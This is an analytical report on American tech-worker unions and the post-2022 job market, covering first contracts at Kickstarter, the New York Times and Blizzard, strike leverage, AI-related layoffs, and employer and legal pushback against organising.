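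On 18 February 2020 Kickstarter's staff voted 46 to 37 to join the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU). OPEIU Local 153's *Kickstarter United NYC-OPEIU 153 Declares Victory and Ends 40+ Day Strike* (2025) calls Kickstarter the first major American tech company to unionise, though fewer than 90 people were eligible to join. The union had no contract yet when Kickstarter cut its workforce in spring 2020, but it negotiated four months' severance pay for the people who lost their jobs. Its first contract followed in June 2022.

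The New York Times Tech Guild is much larger, with between 600 and 700 members at the time of its 2024 strike. Its members are the engineers, designers, analysts and managers who build the newspaper's websites and apps. They do much the same work as staff at a tech company, though the Times is not one. According to the guild's *Let's build the future of journalism together*, two employees first discussed a union in November 2018. The guild announced itself in April 2021, and the Times refused to recognise it ten days later. In March 2022, 83 per cent of voters chose the union. Members ratified a contract in December 2024.

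### Microsoft's neutrality agreement

Workers at Microsoft's games studios could start unions more easily because of a neutrality agreement, an employer's promise not to campaign against a union drive. The events that led to it began in December 2021, when Raven Software, a studio owned by Activision Blizzard, abruptly laid off a dozen of its game testers. Their colleagues went on strike and started a union drive. In May 2022 the testers voted for a union, which Fortune (2022) described as the first at a publicly traded American games company.

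In June 2022, while competition regulators were examining its planned $69 billion purchase of Activision Blizzard, Microsoft signed a neutrality agreement with the Communications Workers of America (CWA). Jacobin's *Video Game Workers at Blizzard Won First Union Contracts* (2026) reports that the union agreed to support the purchase in return. Microsoft (2022) said the agreement would apply at Activision Blizzard only after the purchase closed, which happened in October 2023.

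WashTech also belonged to CWA, but in 1999 Microsoft refused to recognise even one small team of its members. Microsoft's managers may have changed their minds about unions since then, but they also had reason to want a union's support for their $69 billion purchase of Activision Blizzard. Few other tech companies have needed a union's help as much.

Under neutrality, a union can show that it has majority support without an NLRB election. About 300 testers at ZeniMax, another Microsoft games company, were the first to do this. The agreement did not yet cover ZeniMax, but Microsoft applied the same approach there. Fortune (2023) reported that a third-party arbitrator handled the certification and that one tester said there had been no retaliation. At Blizzard, 500 people who work on *World of Warcraft* followed in 2024, then 450 on *Diablo*, 200 on *Overwatch* and 160 in the story and franchise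 team in 2025. By September 2026, CWA had organised 4,000 of Microsoft's games workers.

Negotiating contracts took much longer. The table compares the two contested elections with four of the Microsoft units.

| Unit | People in the unit | Vote or recognition | First contract | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | Fewer than 90 | February 2020, 46 to 37 | June 2022 | 2 years 4 months |
| New York Times Tech Guild | 600 to 700 | March 2022, 83% in favour | December 2024 | 2 years 9 months |
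| Raven testers | Fewer than 30 | May 2022, 19 to 3 | August 2025 | 3 years 3 months |
| ZeniMax testers | About 300 | January 2023 | June 2025 | 2 years 5 months |
| *World of Warcraft* | 500 | July 2024 | September 2026 | 2 years 2 months |
| Activision testers | Nearly 600, later over 260 | March 2024 | December 2026 | 2 years 9 months |

The ZeniMax agreement was Microsoft's first union contract in the United States, according to Tech Edition's *ZeniMax QA workers secure first-ever U.S. union contract with Microsoft* (2025). Microsoft's promise not to campaign against unions made recognition easier but did not commit the company to quick negotiations. The Microsoft units waited about as long for a contract as the staff of the two companies that had opposed their unions.

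Blizzard's workers thought the company was stalling. Grayson (2026), in *After Years Of Company Stalling, Blizzard Workers Win Mega-Contract*, quotes a *Diablo* artist, Mahreen Fatima, who said her team got very few bargaining dates. The *World of Warcraft* team got most of the bargaining time and had to argue for benefits that staff already had, such as the winter break. The two sides spent two days on the free games and in-game money that Blizzard gives its employees. An editor, Alison Veneto, said the company did not want to put these benefits in writing because it could no longer take them away. These are the workers' accounts, and Microsoft had a reason for caution, because the other Blizzard teams expected to build on whatever *World of Warcraft* won. All of the roughly 1,900 workers got the same terms, so the *Diablo* team had a contract about a year after organising.

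When a contract takes a long time, many of the people who chose the union may never benefit from it. According to CWA, nearly 600 testers organised at Activision in March 2024, but the contract they ratified in December 2026 covers just over 260.

### The Alphabet Workers Union

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 135,000 employees at the end of 2020 and probably a similar number of contract staff. Winning an election among so many people could take a decade or more, so the founders of the Alphabet Workers Union formed a minority union instead. They announced it in January 2021 with a little over 200 members and the backing of CWA. Contract staff can join, and members pay 1 per cent of their earnings in dues. The union eventually passed 1,000 members, which is less than 1 per cent of Alphabet's employees.

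The union's clearest results have been for contract staff. In 2021 it took up the case of Shannon Wait, a contractor at a Google data centre in South Carolina whose employer had suspended her after she complained on Facebook about working conditions. She got her job back, and a settlement confirmed that workers there could discuss their pay. The union has also won elections among small groups of workers. In April 2023, contractors who worked on YouTube Music in Texas voted 41 to 0 for it. Google said it was not their employer and refused to bargain, and their jobs ended the following February without a union contract. Alphabet's own engineers have no union contract either.

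A minority union attracts people who already feel strongly enough to pay dues with no prospect of a contract. The labour scholar Eric Blanc raised this concern when he interviewed JS Tan and Redwine for *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc, 2026), saying he had heard that such unions in tech sometimes became "cliquey pockets of self-selecting leftists". Tan replied that workers at companies with tens or hundreds of thousands of employees would probably have to organise this way. A minority union like the Alphabet Workers Union may be the only practical kind for Google's engineers, but its views may not reflect what most of them think.

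### Technology staff at the University of California

The University of California is a public employer, so state law governs its dealings with unions and the NLRB has no role. University Professional and Technical Employees (UPTE), a local union within CWA, already represented some of the university's technology staff, while others did similar work without a union contract.

Jacobin's *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (2026) interviewed Max Belasco, who manages technology at UCLA's law school. He had a union job until the university offered him a new title outside the bargaining unit and called it a promotion. Within a year, raises had brought the colleagues who stayed in the union up to his pay, and he was paying more than they were for health insurance. In May 2026, 2,100 of the University of California's technology staff voted to join UPTE. Members gave the layoff protections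 in the union's latest contract as one reason.

Jacobin calls this the largest effort to organise tech workers in American history. The effort is not a good guide to how engineers at Google would vote, because unions are already common in government jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *UNION MEMBERS* (2026) reports union membership of 32.9 per cent in the public sector and 5.9 per cent in the private sector. Belasco and his colleagues could also compare their terms with the union contract of people they worked beside. Engineers at the Times had a similar advantage, since the newspaper's journalists have had a union for decades, but most software engineers have never worked beside anyone with a union contract.

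### What the contracts contain

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Contracts at the Times and Blizzard replaced this with "just cause", under which a manager needs a fair reason, such as misconduct, to dismiss someone. An employee who disagrees can file a grievance, a formal complaint that may end with a decision by an outside arbitrator. This protects staff who criticise their managers much more strongly than the law on concerted activity does, because they do not have to prove that the company was punishing them for a protest.

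| | New York Times, 2024 | Kickstarter, 2025 | Blizzard, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Guaranteed raises of up to 8.25% over three years, largest for the lowest paid; extra pay for on-call work | Minimum salary that rises with the cost of living | Wage increases |
| Job security | Just cause; layoff protections | Limits on replacing full-time staff with contractors | Just cause; severance; right to return to open jobs for 14 months |
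| Place and hours | Flexible hybrid schedules | Four-day, 32-hour week | Three office days a week; existing remote staff can stay remote |
| AI | Protections on generative AI | No replacing a role with AI; managers must consult staff if AI changes a role | Company must discuss, evaluate and bargain over AI's effects on work |

The terms come from the NewsGuild of New York's *NY NEWSGUILD, NY TIMES REACH TENTATIVE DEAL ON HISTORIC FIRST TECH CONTRACT* (2024), the Tech Guild, OPEIU Local 153, Comics Beat, CWA and Jacobin. Unions wrote several of these summaries and tend to describe their own contracts favourably.

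The raises are fairly modest, and much of what the unions won preserves conditions that staff already had. Kickstarter's employees had worked four days a week for years before they struck to keep that schedule. About a quarter of the Blizzard workers are remote, and without the new guarantee the company could have told them to move across the country or leave. People who can easily find another job need such guarantees less, so the demand for them suggests that these workers no longer trusted the job market to protect them. That counts against the Californian ideology's claim that individual contracts and job mobility serve workers better than collective bargaining.

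Just-cause protection does not stop a company from cutting jobs to save money, so Blizzard's workers negotiated separate terms for layoffs. Anyone laid off gets at least four weeks' severance pay plus a week for every six months of service, up to 39 weeks. Before laying off an employee, Blizzard must let go any contractor it hired in the previous year for a similar job, and it cannot replace the employee with a contractor for another year. Microsoft, which owns Blizzard, had laid off 1,600 people earlier in 2026 and planned to cut 1,600 more.

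Kickstarter has the strictest of the three AI clauses, and a dispute over it began within months. Brooklyn Borough President (2026) reported that the company dismissed four union members on 11 February 2026 and moved several others out of the bargaining unit. One of the four, Jason Featheringham, said that Kickstarter had given his work to outside contractors who used AI. The union filed grievances and NLRB charges, alleging that the company had broken the contract and retaliated against union leaders. If the allegations are correct, even a clearly worded clause did not prevent the dismissals, though it did give the union grounds to challenge them.

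### What a US employer must bargain over

None of these contracts gives staff control over what the company makes. The main reason is the National Labor Relations Act, which requires employers to bargain only over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these mandatory subjects. An employer can refuse a union's proposals on them, but it generally cannot change those terms on its own until the talks have reached a genuine deadlock. A union can raise other lawful topics, called permissive subjects, but the employer can decline to discuss them, and the union cannot lawfully hold up the contract over them.

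In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled on which business decisions an employer must bargain over with a union. A New York cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home in a dispute over fees and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. Their union wanted to bargain over the decision, but the Court ruled that the company could make it alone and had to bargain only over its effects on the workers, such as severance pay. The Court also named "product type and design" among the decisions that affect employment only indirectly and so normally belong to management. It treated the order of layoffs and recalls as clearly a matter for bargaining.

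AI raises both kinds of question. If a games studio wants to use AI to do its testers' work, the effect on their jobs is a mandatory subject. Whether players will enjoy a game with AI-generated art is a question of product design. Blizzard's contract could blur the distinction a little. Fatima told Jacobin it would let staff consider how AI affects the quality of the product as well as their own skills and workflow.

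A recognised union of Google engineers would have faced the same limit during the Project Maven protests of 2018. It could have sought a right for engineers to refuse transfers to military work, since assignments are a working condition, but it could not have made Google bargain over whether to sell software to the Pentagon.

An employer can voluntarily agree to discuss such things. Kickstarter's 2025 contract provides for a regular forum where staff can give their views on how the business operates. Kickstarter's union grew partly out of a dispute over what the website should host, but its members went on strike over pay and hours.

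A newspaper's product is its articles, and the NewsGuild has been cautious about taking positions on them. When Times contributors criticised the paper's coverage of transgender issues in 2023, the union said it took "no position on the subject matter of editorial coverage", according to The Objective (2024), a news site about journalism. The Tech Guild's negotiations also did not cover the Times's reporting on Gaza. Benjamin Harnett, an engineer and union steward, argued that people with secure jobs feel freer to speak about other matters. A critic of the paper's coverage told The Objective that a culture of fear would remain even with a strong union, and that just-cause protections do not cover everything.

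Even a very successful American union would therefore leave most of the Californian ideology's claim about founders and owners intact. The union can limit how a company treats the people who build a product, but the owners can still decide what the product is.

### The Tech Guild's election-week strike

The Tech Guild timed its strike to do as much damage as possible. In September 2024, after more than two years of talks, 95 per cent of members who voted authorised a strike. Negotiators went from meeting once or twice a month to sometimes meeting several times a week, but they did not reach a deal. On Monday 4 November, the day before the presidential election, the guild walked out over alleged unfair labour practices. Its members ran everything from website maintenance to the "needle", a dial that shows the likely winner as votes come in. According to Fortune (2024), the Times had planned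 ways to limit the effect on its election coverage.

About 100 guild members kept working, so roughly five in six took part in the strike. The Objective reported that some 400 people, including those 100 and many contractors, kept the technology running during the election. The website had no major outages, and most election features worked.

The two sides disagreed about the rest. TheWrap's *New York Times Tech Workers End Strike Without Deal* (2024) quotes the guild as saying that the needle was not live on election night, that apps loaded slowly and that emails contained "hundreds of thousands of broken links". The claim about the needle was at best partly true. According to *New york times tech workers strike end* (2024), the Times did run its needles for the presidential race, and the missing ones were for other state-level contests. Harnett added that readers would not have noticed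 some of the damage, such as problems with targeted advertising and recruiting new subscribers, but he gave no figures.

The strikers went back after eight days without a deal. Managers told them the strike had cost them 2.3 per cent of their annual wages, or more than $3,500 each on average, which implies average pay of around $150,000. Supporters gave more than $250,000 to the strike fund, which would be about $500 for each striker. The guild had also asked readers not to play Wordle or use the Times's cooking app, and offered its own games website instead, which attracted more than 320,000 users. It is unclear whether the paper lost any subscribers as a result.

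Managers said after the strike that the two sides were as far apart as before. But talks resumed on 18 November, the union announced a tentative agreement on 11 December, and 93 per cent of voters ratified it on 19 December. Harnett had predicted something like this, saying that after earlier protests by Times staff, the company had also insisted it would never improve its offer, then did so some weeks later.

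The strike seems to have had little effect on pay. Before it, the Times had publicly offered raises of 2.5 per cent a year, or 7.7 per cent compounded over three years. The guaranteed raises in the final contract were at most 8.25 per cent. Managers also maintained that their offer already met the guild's central demands, including just cause. The strike probably helped to end a negotiation that had begun in July 2022, but the public evidence does not show that it greatly improved the terms.

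### Tan and Redwine's argument about leverage

Tan and Redwine think the Times strike exposed a general weakness in the usual union strategy, which depends on workers knowing where their leverage lies. If workers at a car plant walk out, the plant makes no cars that day. But as Tan told Blanc, a large share of tech workers are in research and development, building features and products that will earn money later. If they stop work, the company can keep selling what it already has.

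Suppose a company has 100 engineers, of whom 10 keep the current product running and 90 are building next year's version. If all 100 strike for a week, customers keep paying for the current product. The company loses income only if something breaks that managers and contractors cannot fix. The new version may be a week late, or the engineers may make up the time when they return.

Tan and Redwine argue that tech workers have leverage but that it varies between teams and companies, so organisers in each campaign have to find out which workers could cause immediate losses. They also doubt that the traditional route to union recognition will work at the largest cloud companies, where Redwine thinks it would take a decade or more. Their criticism is more credible than the same argument from an employer, because both once believed in that route and Redwine helped to organise Kickstarter's union.

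One reply is that existing products also need work. Links break, security faults appear and customers complain, so a strike should do more damage the longer it lasts. Eight days may have been too short. Kickstarter's staff struck for 42 days in October and November 2025, after 85 per cent had voted to strike, according to Graphic Policy's *Kickstarter United Ends its Six-Week Strike with a Victory* (2025). They won the salary floor and strong protection for the four-day week. Any permanent return to five days now requires bargaining, and staff can strike over it after 12 weeks if the two sides cannot agree.

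Kickstarter's bargaining unit had only 59 people, and some of them answered users' questions or investigated suspicious projects. That work piles up when nobody does it, and a small company has few other people to do it. Kickstarter also agreed to pay for a month of the strikers' health insurance, which most employers would not do. The strike shows that tech workers can win a strike, but Google would have far more managers and contractors to cover for strikers. Twitter, where a union drive failed, stayed online after Elon Musk cut most of its staff in 2022, though with more faults. That supports Tan's view that maintenance gives most engineers less power than they might expect.

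Scarce skills give workers more leverage where a delay would let a rival get ahead. If only a few hundred people can do a job, contractors cannot fill in for them, and a month's lost research could hurt the company more than a month's lost sales. However, people with rare skills can also threaten to leave without a union's help. Tan and Redwine say that this individual bargaining power weakened for most tech workers from 2022, when companies began to cut costs and jobs. A strike by engineers whom the company already planned to lay off would put little pressure on it.

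Unions can also win contracts without striking. Blizzard's workers marched outside the company's headquarters, and their teams began to act together in the last few months of bargaining. They ratified their contracts days before BlizzCon, the company's fan convention. Activision's testers authorised a strike when their talks stalled, then got a contract without walking out. The announcement came weeks after the release of a new *Call of Duty*, part of a series that has brought in more than $40 billion since 2003. Games companies earn much of their money around a few big releases, so at certain times their staff's work on a future product is about to bring in money. It isn't certain that the timing made the difference in either case.

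The threat of a strike can work if managers think the strike might hurt them, even if it would not. That helps to explain why the Times guild had a deal a month after its strike ended. Tan and Redwine's argument accounts less well for that deal than for the website staying up. It is more convincing about Google and Amazon, where engineers have no contract and the companies could easily cope with a strike by a few hundred of them.

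### Union membership over ten years

Unions have grown at several well-known companies, but the share of all technology workers who belong to one has not. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys a sample of American households about union membership each year. The table combines its latest release with its figures for earlier years.

| Year | Union members in computer and mathematical jobs | Share of those jobs | Share of all employees |
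|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 169,000 | 4.2% | 11.1% |
| 2015 | 162,000 | 3.9% | 11.1% |
| 2016 | 166,000 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 2023 | 242,000 | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| 2024 | 228,000 | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| 2025 | 239,000 | 3.7% | 10.0% |

The number of union members among computer workers rose by 77,000, or 48 per cent, between 2015 and 2025. Employment in these jobs grew faster, by 55 per cent, so the membership rate slipped from 3.9 to 3.7 per cent. The rate was probably flat, because a change that small could be sampling error and the 2025 figures leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey. The rate for all employees fell more, from 11.1 to 10.0 per cent.

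The share of computer workers represented by a union, including non-members, fell from 5.3 to 4.4 per cent over the same decade. This is a slightly better measure of bargaining than membership, because it includes everyone covered by a union contract.

These figures are only a rough guide to the tech industry because they include programmers at banks, hospitals and government agencies, and leave out games artists and many product managers. Some of the union members probably work for governments and joined long-established unions. Full-time union members in these occupations had median earnings of $1,665 a week in 2025, compared with $2,045 for people without a union. Among all full-time employees, however, union members earned more. The gap in these occupations probably exists because the best-paid programmers work for companies where unions are rare, not because unions cut pay.

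Recent successes are small compared with the size of the workforce. Even if all 4,000 games workers whom CWA has organised at Microsoft counted as computer workers, they would make up about 0.06 per cent of the 6.5 million people in computer and mathematical jobs. The 2,100 University of California staff, who voted after these figures were collected, would add another 0.03 percentage points. Raising the union membership rate by one percentage point would take about 65,000 new members.

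More people may want a union than have one. In an early 2026 Game Developers Conference survey, 82 per cent of American games workers who responded supported unionising. New groups also keep forming. Slashdot's *Internet Archive Staffers Are Unionizing* (2026) reported in November that more than 80 of the 124 eligible employees at the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, had voted to join CWA. It would take several hundred votes of that size to raise the national rate by one point.

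## How employers responded, and what changed after 2022

The Google employees who signed the Project Maven letter in 2018 had little to fear from losing their jobs, because plenty of other companies wanted to hire them. That protection weakened from 2022, when higher interest rates led technology companies to hire fewer people and lay off many employees. Some employers had begun to restrict protest before then, but the weaker job market made doing so less risky for them.

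### Why protest was safer before 2022

Suppose an engineer earns $200,000 a year and her employer dismisses her for organising a petition. She loses about $17,000 in pay if she takes a month to find an equally good job, and $150,000 if she takes nine months. Engineers on H-1B work visas face a bigger risk, since they generally have 60 days to find a new employer, change their visa status or leave the country.

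A tight labour market also restrains employers, because replacing an engineer may take months and her friends at the company could leave too. Tan told Blanc that companies used to compete for staff with perks and freedom at work, and that they often lived up to the progressive values many employees expected.

The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5 per cent by mid-2023 to bring down inflation. Tech companies were unusually exposed to higher rates because many of their engineers build products that will not earn money for years. $1 million due in ten years is worth about $905,000 today at an interest rate of 1 per cent, but about $614,000 at 5 per cent, so fewer long-term projects justify their engineers' salaries. Investors also became less willing to fund start-ups that were losing money.

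### Layoffs and vacancies by year

The website Layoffs.fyi counts tech layoffs around the world. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find work, counts the job cuts that US employers announce. The job site Indeed publishes an index of vacancies.

| Year | Layoffs worldwide (Layoffs.fyi) | US tech cuts announced (Challenger) | US software vacancies on Indeed (February 2020 = 100) |
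|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 165,269 | 97,171 | About 230 at the peak |
| 2023 | About 264,000 | 168,032 | Falling steeply |
| 2024 | 152,922 | About 134,000 | About 72 in February |
| 2025 | 122,549 | About 154,000 | 66 in February |
| 2026 | 123,305 by 2 September | 178,450 by the end of November | About 73 in June |

Most of the Layoffs.fyi totals come from Semjonova's *2026 Tech Layoffs Already Exceed the 2025 Total* (2026), NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026). Challenger's recent figures come from Fortune (2026) and Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). The vacancy figures come from FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, Gergely's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* and Indeed Hiring Lab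 (2026). Gergely's comparisons with February 2025 imply the figures for 2022 and 2024.

Layoffs peaked in 2023 by Layoffs.fyi's count and in 2026 by Challenger's. Challenger counts planned layoffs, which companies may carry out later or not at all, and the two trackers probably define the industry differently. Both counts show heavy cuts continuing long after companies had time to correct their pandemic hiring. The 2026 cuts came in bursts. James (2026), in *US tech layoffs record single-highest month in two years*, reported 38,242 in May, while Blumenfeld counted 6,949 in November.

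The average layoff has also grown, from 278 people per company in 2024 to 427 in 2026, based on Layoffs.fyi's totals. Oracle, Amazon and Dell made some of the biggest cuts. Job losses therefore seem to have shifted towards large employers, where most of the well-known staff protests took place.

Vacancies have recovered a little, rising 14 per cent in the year to April 2026 according to Indeed Hiring Lab, but hiring was still weak. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. By November tech companies had fewer open engineering jobs than in March.

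Most tech workers kept their jobs through this period. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) noted that employment in computing and mathematical occupations fell by only 2 per cent in 2024 and was still 19 per cent above its 2019 level. But workers had less chance of moving to another job. The Californian ideology's claim that mobility serves workers better than collective bargaining depends on a labour market like that of 2018 or 2021. When the market weakened, individual engineers lost bargaining power just as they became more likely to need it.

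The loss was uneven. In early 2025, advertisements for machine learning engineers were 59 per cent above their early 2020 level, while those for software engineers were 49 per cent below theirs. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that software listings had risen 15 per cent while young developers' employment had fallen 20 per cent, and that senior and AI-related jobs led the recovery. An experienced AI researcher can probably still risk antagonising an employer, but a recent graduate who does so may not find another job.

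### How many of the cuts AI explains

AI cannot have started the decline in tech vacancies, because nearly half of the net fall between early 2022 and July 2025 came before the release of ChatGPT, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. From late 2023, tech vacancies also moved roughly in line with those in jobs that AI could not easily do, such as nursing and construction. Gergely attributes most of the fall to interest rates, but notes that they do not explain why very profitable companies such as Microsoft and Google hired less. Overhiring is another likely cause. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, told CIO Dive that companies were partly correcting for the extra staff they took on after the pandemic.

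This evidence is less relevant to 2026, because AI coding tools have improved greatly since then. Employers now blame AI for far more cuts. Across all industries they attributed 54,836 cuts to it in 2025 and 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). These are the employers' own explanations, and a company looks better to investors if it says it is adopting AI than if it admits it hired too many people. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) doubted that labour market data supported these explanations.

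"Because of AI" can also mean that a company is cutting staff to pay for AI, whether or not AI can do their work. Meta gave roughly this reason for laying off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, in May 2026. Janelle Gale, its head of personnel, told staff in April that the cuts would make the company more efficient and help "offset the other investments we're making", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta to Cut 10% of Staff as Company Centers AI Initiatives* (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) reported that Meta also dropped plans to fill 6,000 vacancies.

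Meta's savings from cutting jobs are small compared with its investments. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce*, put the company's planned capital spending for 2026 at between $125 billion and $145 billion, up from $72 billion in 2025. Even at a generous estimate of $500,000 a year for each of the 14,000 jobs, Meta would save $7 billion, less than 6 per cent of the lower figure. It had also just reported a quarterly profit of $26.7 billion, so it could have kept these people. Axios' *Meta to lay off 8,000 as part of AI efficiency push* (2026) suggested that large tech companies were using layoffs to appeal to investors. Meta also moved another 7,000 employees into AI work, so it was partly changing what its staff did.

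The May cuts brought Meta's total layoffs since November 2022 to more than 33,000, according to The Next Web (2026). Yet the company had ended 2025 with 78,865 employees, 6 per cent more than a year before, because it kept hiring between layoffs. Repeated rounds of cuts may frighten a worker who is deciding whether to sign a petition more than one large round would, since managers will soon be choosing names again.

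### Coinbase and Basecamp restrict political talk

Some employers restricted political discussion while engineers could still easily find other jobs. In June 2020 employees at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, walked out after the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, declined to make a statement supporting Black Lives Matter. That September Armstrong announced that the company would not take up causes unrelated to its mission and that employees should not debate them at work. He offered four to six months' pay to anyone who preferred to leave. About 60 people, or 5 per cent of the staff, accepted.

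Basecamp, a company that makes project management software, did something similar in April 2021. Its staff had been arguing about an old list of customers' names that some employees found funny and others considered racist. The founders banned "societal and political discussions" from the company's internal system and offered up to six months' pay to anyone who wanted to leave. About a third of the nearly 60 employees left within days.

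These departures show how many employees a company could lose over such a rule in 2021. An employer who introduced one in 2024 could expect fewer people to resign, and so might not need to offer as much. But since both companies acted during a hiring boom, a weak labour market can't have been the original reason for restricting political talk.

Private employers in the United States have wide freedom to make these rules, because the constitutional right to free speech restrains only the government. But they cannot forbid staff to discuss pay or working conditions with one another, which is protected concerted activity. The boundary between political speech and protected discussion is unclear, since an employee who says the company promotes too few black engineers is talking about both politics and working conditions.

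Coinbase itself stayed involved in politics. Armstrong's rule made an exception for issues related to the company's mission, and Coinbase later gave tens of millions of dollars to a super PAC that supports candidates friendly to cryptocurrency. The rule left the company's political positions to its leaders, which is close to the idea in the Californian ideology that founders and owners should decide what is built.

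### The end of the Twitter union drive

In early 2022, a group of Twitter employees who called themselves the Starlings began organising a union in secret. Jacobin's *Reckoning With the Failures of Tech Worker Organizing* (2026) describes how they worked out which colleagues supported or opposed a union and spoke to them one by one. Redwine joined that year, and Tan joined a few months later.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October. The company then laid off about half of its 7,500 staff, Fortune (2023) reported. The cuts fell heavily on teams where the union had organisers, including trust and safety, which dealt with abuse on the site. Twitter's staff directory went offline and its offices closed for a time, so the remaining organisers had trouble finding their colleagues.

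Musk may well have ended the Starlings' drive without knowing about it. They had tried to keep it hidden from managers, and he had other reasons to dislike trust and safety, whose decisions about what users could post he had criticised. A campaign that depends on personal trust can collapse when half the people involved suddenly leave, even if the employer is not targeting organisers. The Starlings had also not yet won recognition, which would at least have let them demand bargaining over severance.

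### Google's dismissals over Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024 Google employees who opposed it occupied parts of the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business. Police arrested nine of them that evening. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 20 more over the following week. Organisers said some of those dismissed had not taken part in the sit-ins, but Google said it had confirmed that all of them were involved in disruption.

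Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that Google was a business and not a place to "debate politics". In 2018 he had answered the Maven letter by writing a set of AI principles. The job market may explain part of the difference, since Google had laid off 12,000 people in 2023, but occupying an executive's office is also much more disruptive than signing a letter and has weaker legal protection. Nimbus was probably also harder for Google to give up because it was a much larger contract than Maven.

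Google had become less tolerant of employee activism before the layoffs. In August 2019 it told employees to avoid disruptive arguments about politics at work, and that November it dismissed four employees who had been active in protests, saying they had broken its data security rules. The weak market after 2022 seems to have strengthened this policy.

### Legal attacks on the labour board

Employees who think a company has punished them for organising usually have to complain to the National Labor Relations Board. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, responded to one such case by arguing that the board was unconstitutional.

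In June 2022 SpaceX employees circulated an open letter that criticised Musk's public behaviour and asked the company to distance itself from it. SpaceX dismissed eight people involved. Lawyers for the National Labor Relations Board brought a case against the company in January 2024, and SpaceX sued the board the next day. It argued mainly that the law unconstitutionally prevented the president from removing board members and the agency's judges at will. Amazon and other employers have made similar arguments. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that SpaceX would probably win and stopped the board from pursuing its case while the company's lawsuit continued.

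By then, President Trump had weakened the board more than any lawsuit had. In January 2025 he fired one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox, leaving two members when the board needs three to decide cases. Apart from a few weeks when a court reinstated Wilcox, the board could not issue decisions for the rest of the year. Its regional offices kept running elections and investigating complaints, but an employer that lost could appeal to the board in Washington, and it did not have to bargain or rehire anyone while the appeal was pending.

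The Senate confirmed two of Trump's nominees to the National Labor Relations Board in December 2025, so the board could decide cases again in 2026 and had a Republican majority. In February it dropped the SpaceX case, saying the company came under a separate labour law for railways and airlines. The term of David Prouty, its only Democratic appointee, ran until late August 2026, and the board needed a new member to keep its quorum without him.

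A slow or unsympathetic board hurts tech workers most when they have few other job offers. In 2018 an engineer whom Google dismissed illegally could take another job while her case went on, but someone who has been looking for work for nine months needs the remedy sooner.

### Why some executives turned right

Tan told Blanc that many tech employers moved to the right because of unrest among their staff, which they blamed on progressive politics. He says companies then cut diversity staff, AI ethics teams and content moderators, partly to regain power over workers. Smith (2026) similarly writes in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* that tech's owners turned to authoritarianism and austerity to crush the workers' movement.

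Marc Andreessen, one of those owners, said something fairly close to this in a *New York Times* interview in January 2025. He recalled that young employees had arrived from elite universities with radical politics in the early 2010s and said that staff had tried to turn companies into engines of social change. He also said that the workforce was "going feral" and that some companies had feared riots on their own campuses. Andreessen and Tan are on opposite sides, so their agreement makes the account somewhat more credible. But both have a reason to exaggerate, Tan to make the movement look powerful and Andreessen to make his change of party look like self-defence.

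Andreessen's emphasis was different when he endorsed Trump in July 2024. He and his partner Ben Horowitz talked mainly about policy on their podcast, including the Biden administration's approach to cryptocurrency and AI. Andreessen said the last straw was a proposed tax on very wealthy people's unrealised gains, meaning increases in the value of shares they had not sold. His firm had raised more than $7 billion for cryptocurrency investments. He had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, several years after the radical graduates supposedly arrived.

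The timing does not fit Musk well either. He did complain about progressive politics, but he announced in May 2022 that he would vote Republican. The SpaceX letter came a month later, so his own engineers' protest cannot have caused that decision.

The main explanations predict that different people should have moved furthest:

| Explanation | Who should have moved furthest | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
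| Staff unrest | Executives whose own employees protested most | Google and Microsoft had many protests, but neither chief executive endorsed Trump |
| Interest rates | Founders and investors who relied on cheap money | Rates explain layoffs better than they explain votes |
| Antitrust | Leaders of the largest companies, and investors who sell start-ups to them | Trump's first administration sued both Google and Facebook |
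| Cryptocurrency rules | People with large cryptocurrency businesses | Many executives who warmed to Trump had none |
| Tax | People with large unsold shareholdings | Most founders in the 2017 survey wanted higher taxes on top incomes |

Researchers could compare the explanations by matching executives' donations with the dates of protests at their companies. If Tan is right, executives whose companies had a large protest should have given more to Republicans afterwards than executives at similar companies without one. If the cryptocurrency explanation is right, donations should have shifted around 2022 and 2023, when US regulators became stricter, and mainly among people who owned a lot of cryptocurrency. Private messages from the time would be better evidence than interviews, because people tend to give neater accounts of their reasons afterwards.

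On the present evidence, staff unrest explains executives' management decisions better than it explains their votes. Coinbase, Basecamp and Google all became stricter after internal disputes, and their decisions did not depend on a Republican being president. The cuts to diversity and ethics teams are ambiguous, because those teams rarely bring in revenue and would be obvious targets for cost-cutting. After January 2025 companies also had to consider an administration hostile to diversity programmes. Unrest probably made some executives more receptive to Trump, though for Andreessen, at least, its effect is hard to separate from that of his financial interests.

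### Whether insecurity suppresses organising

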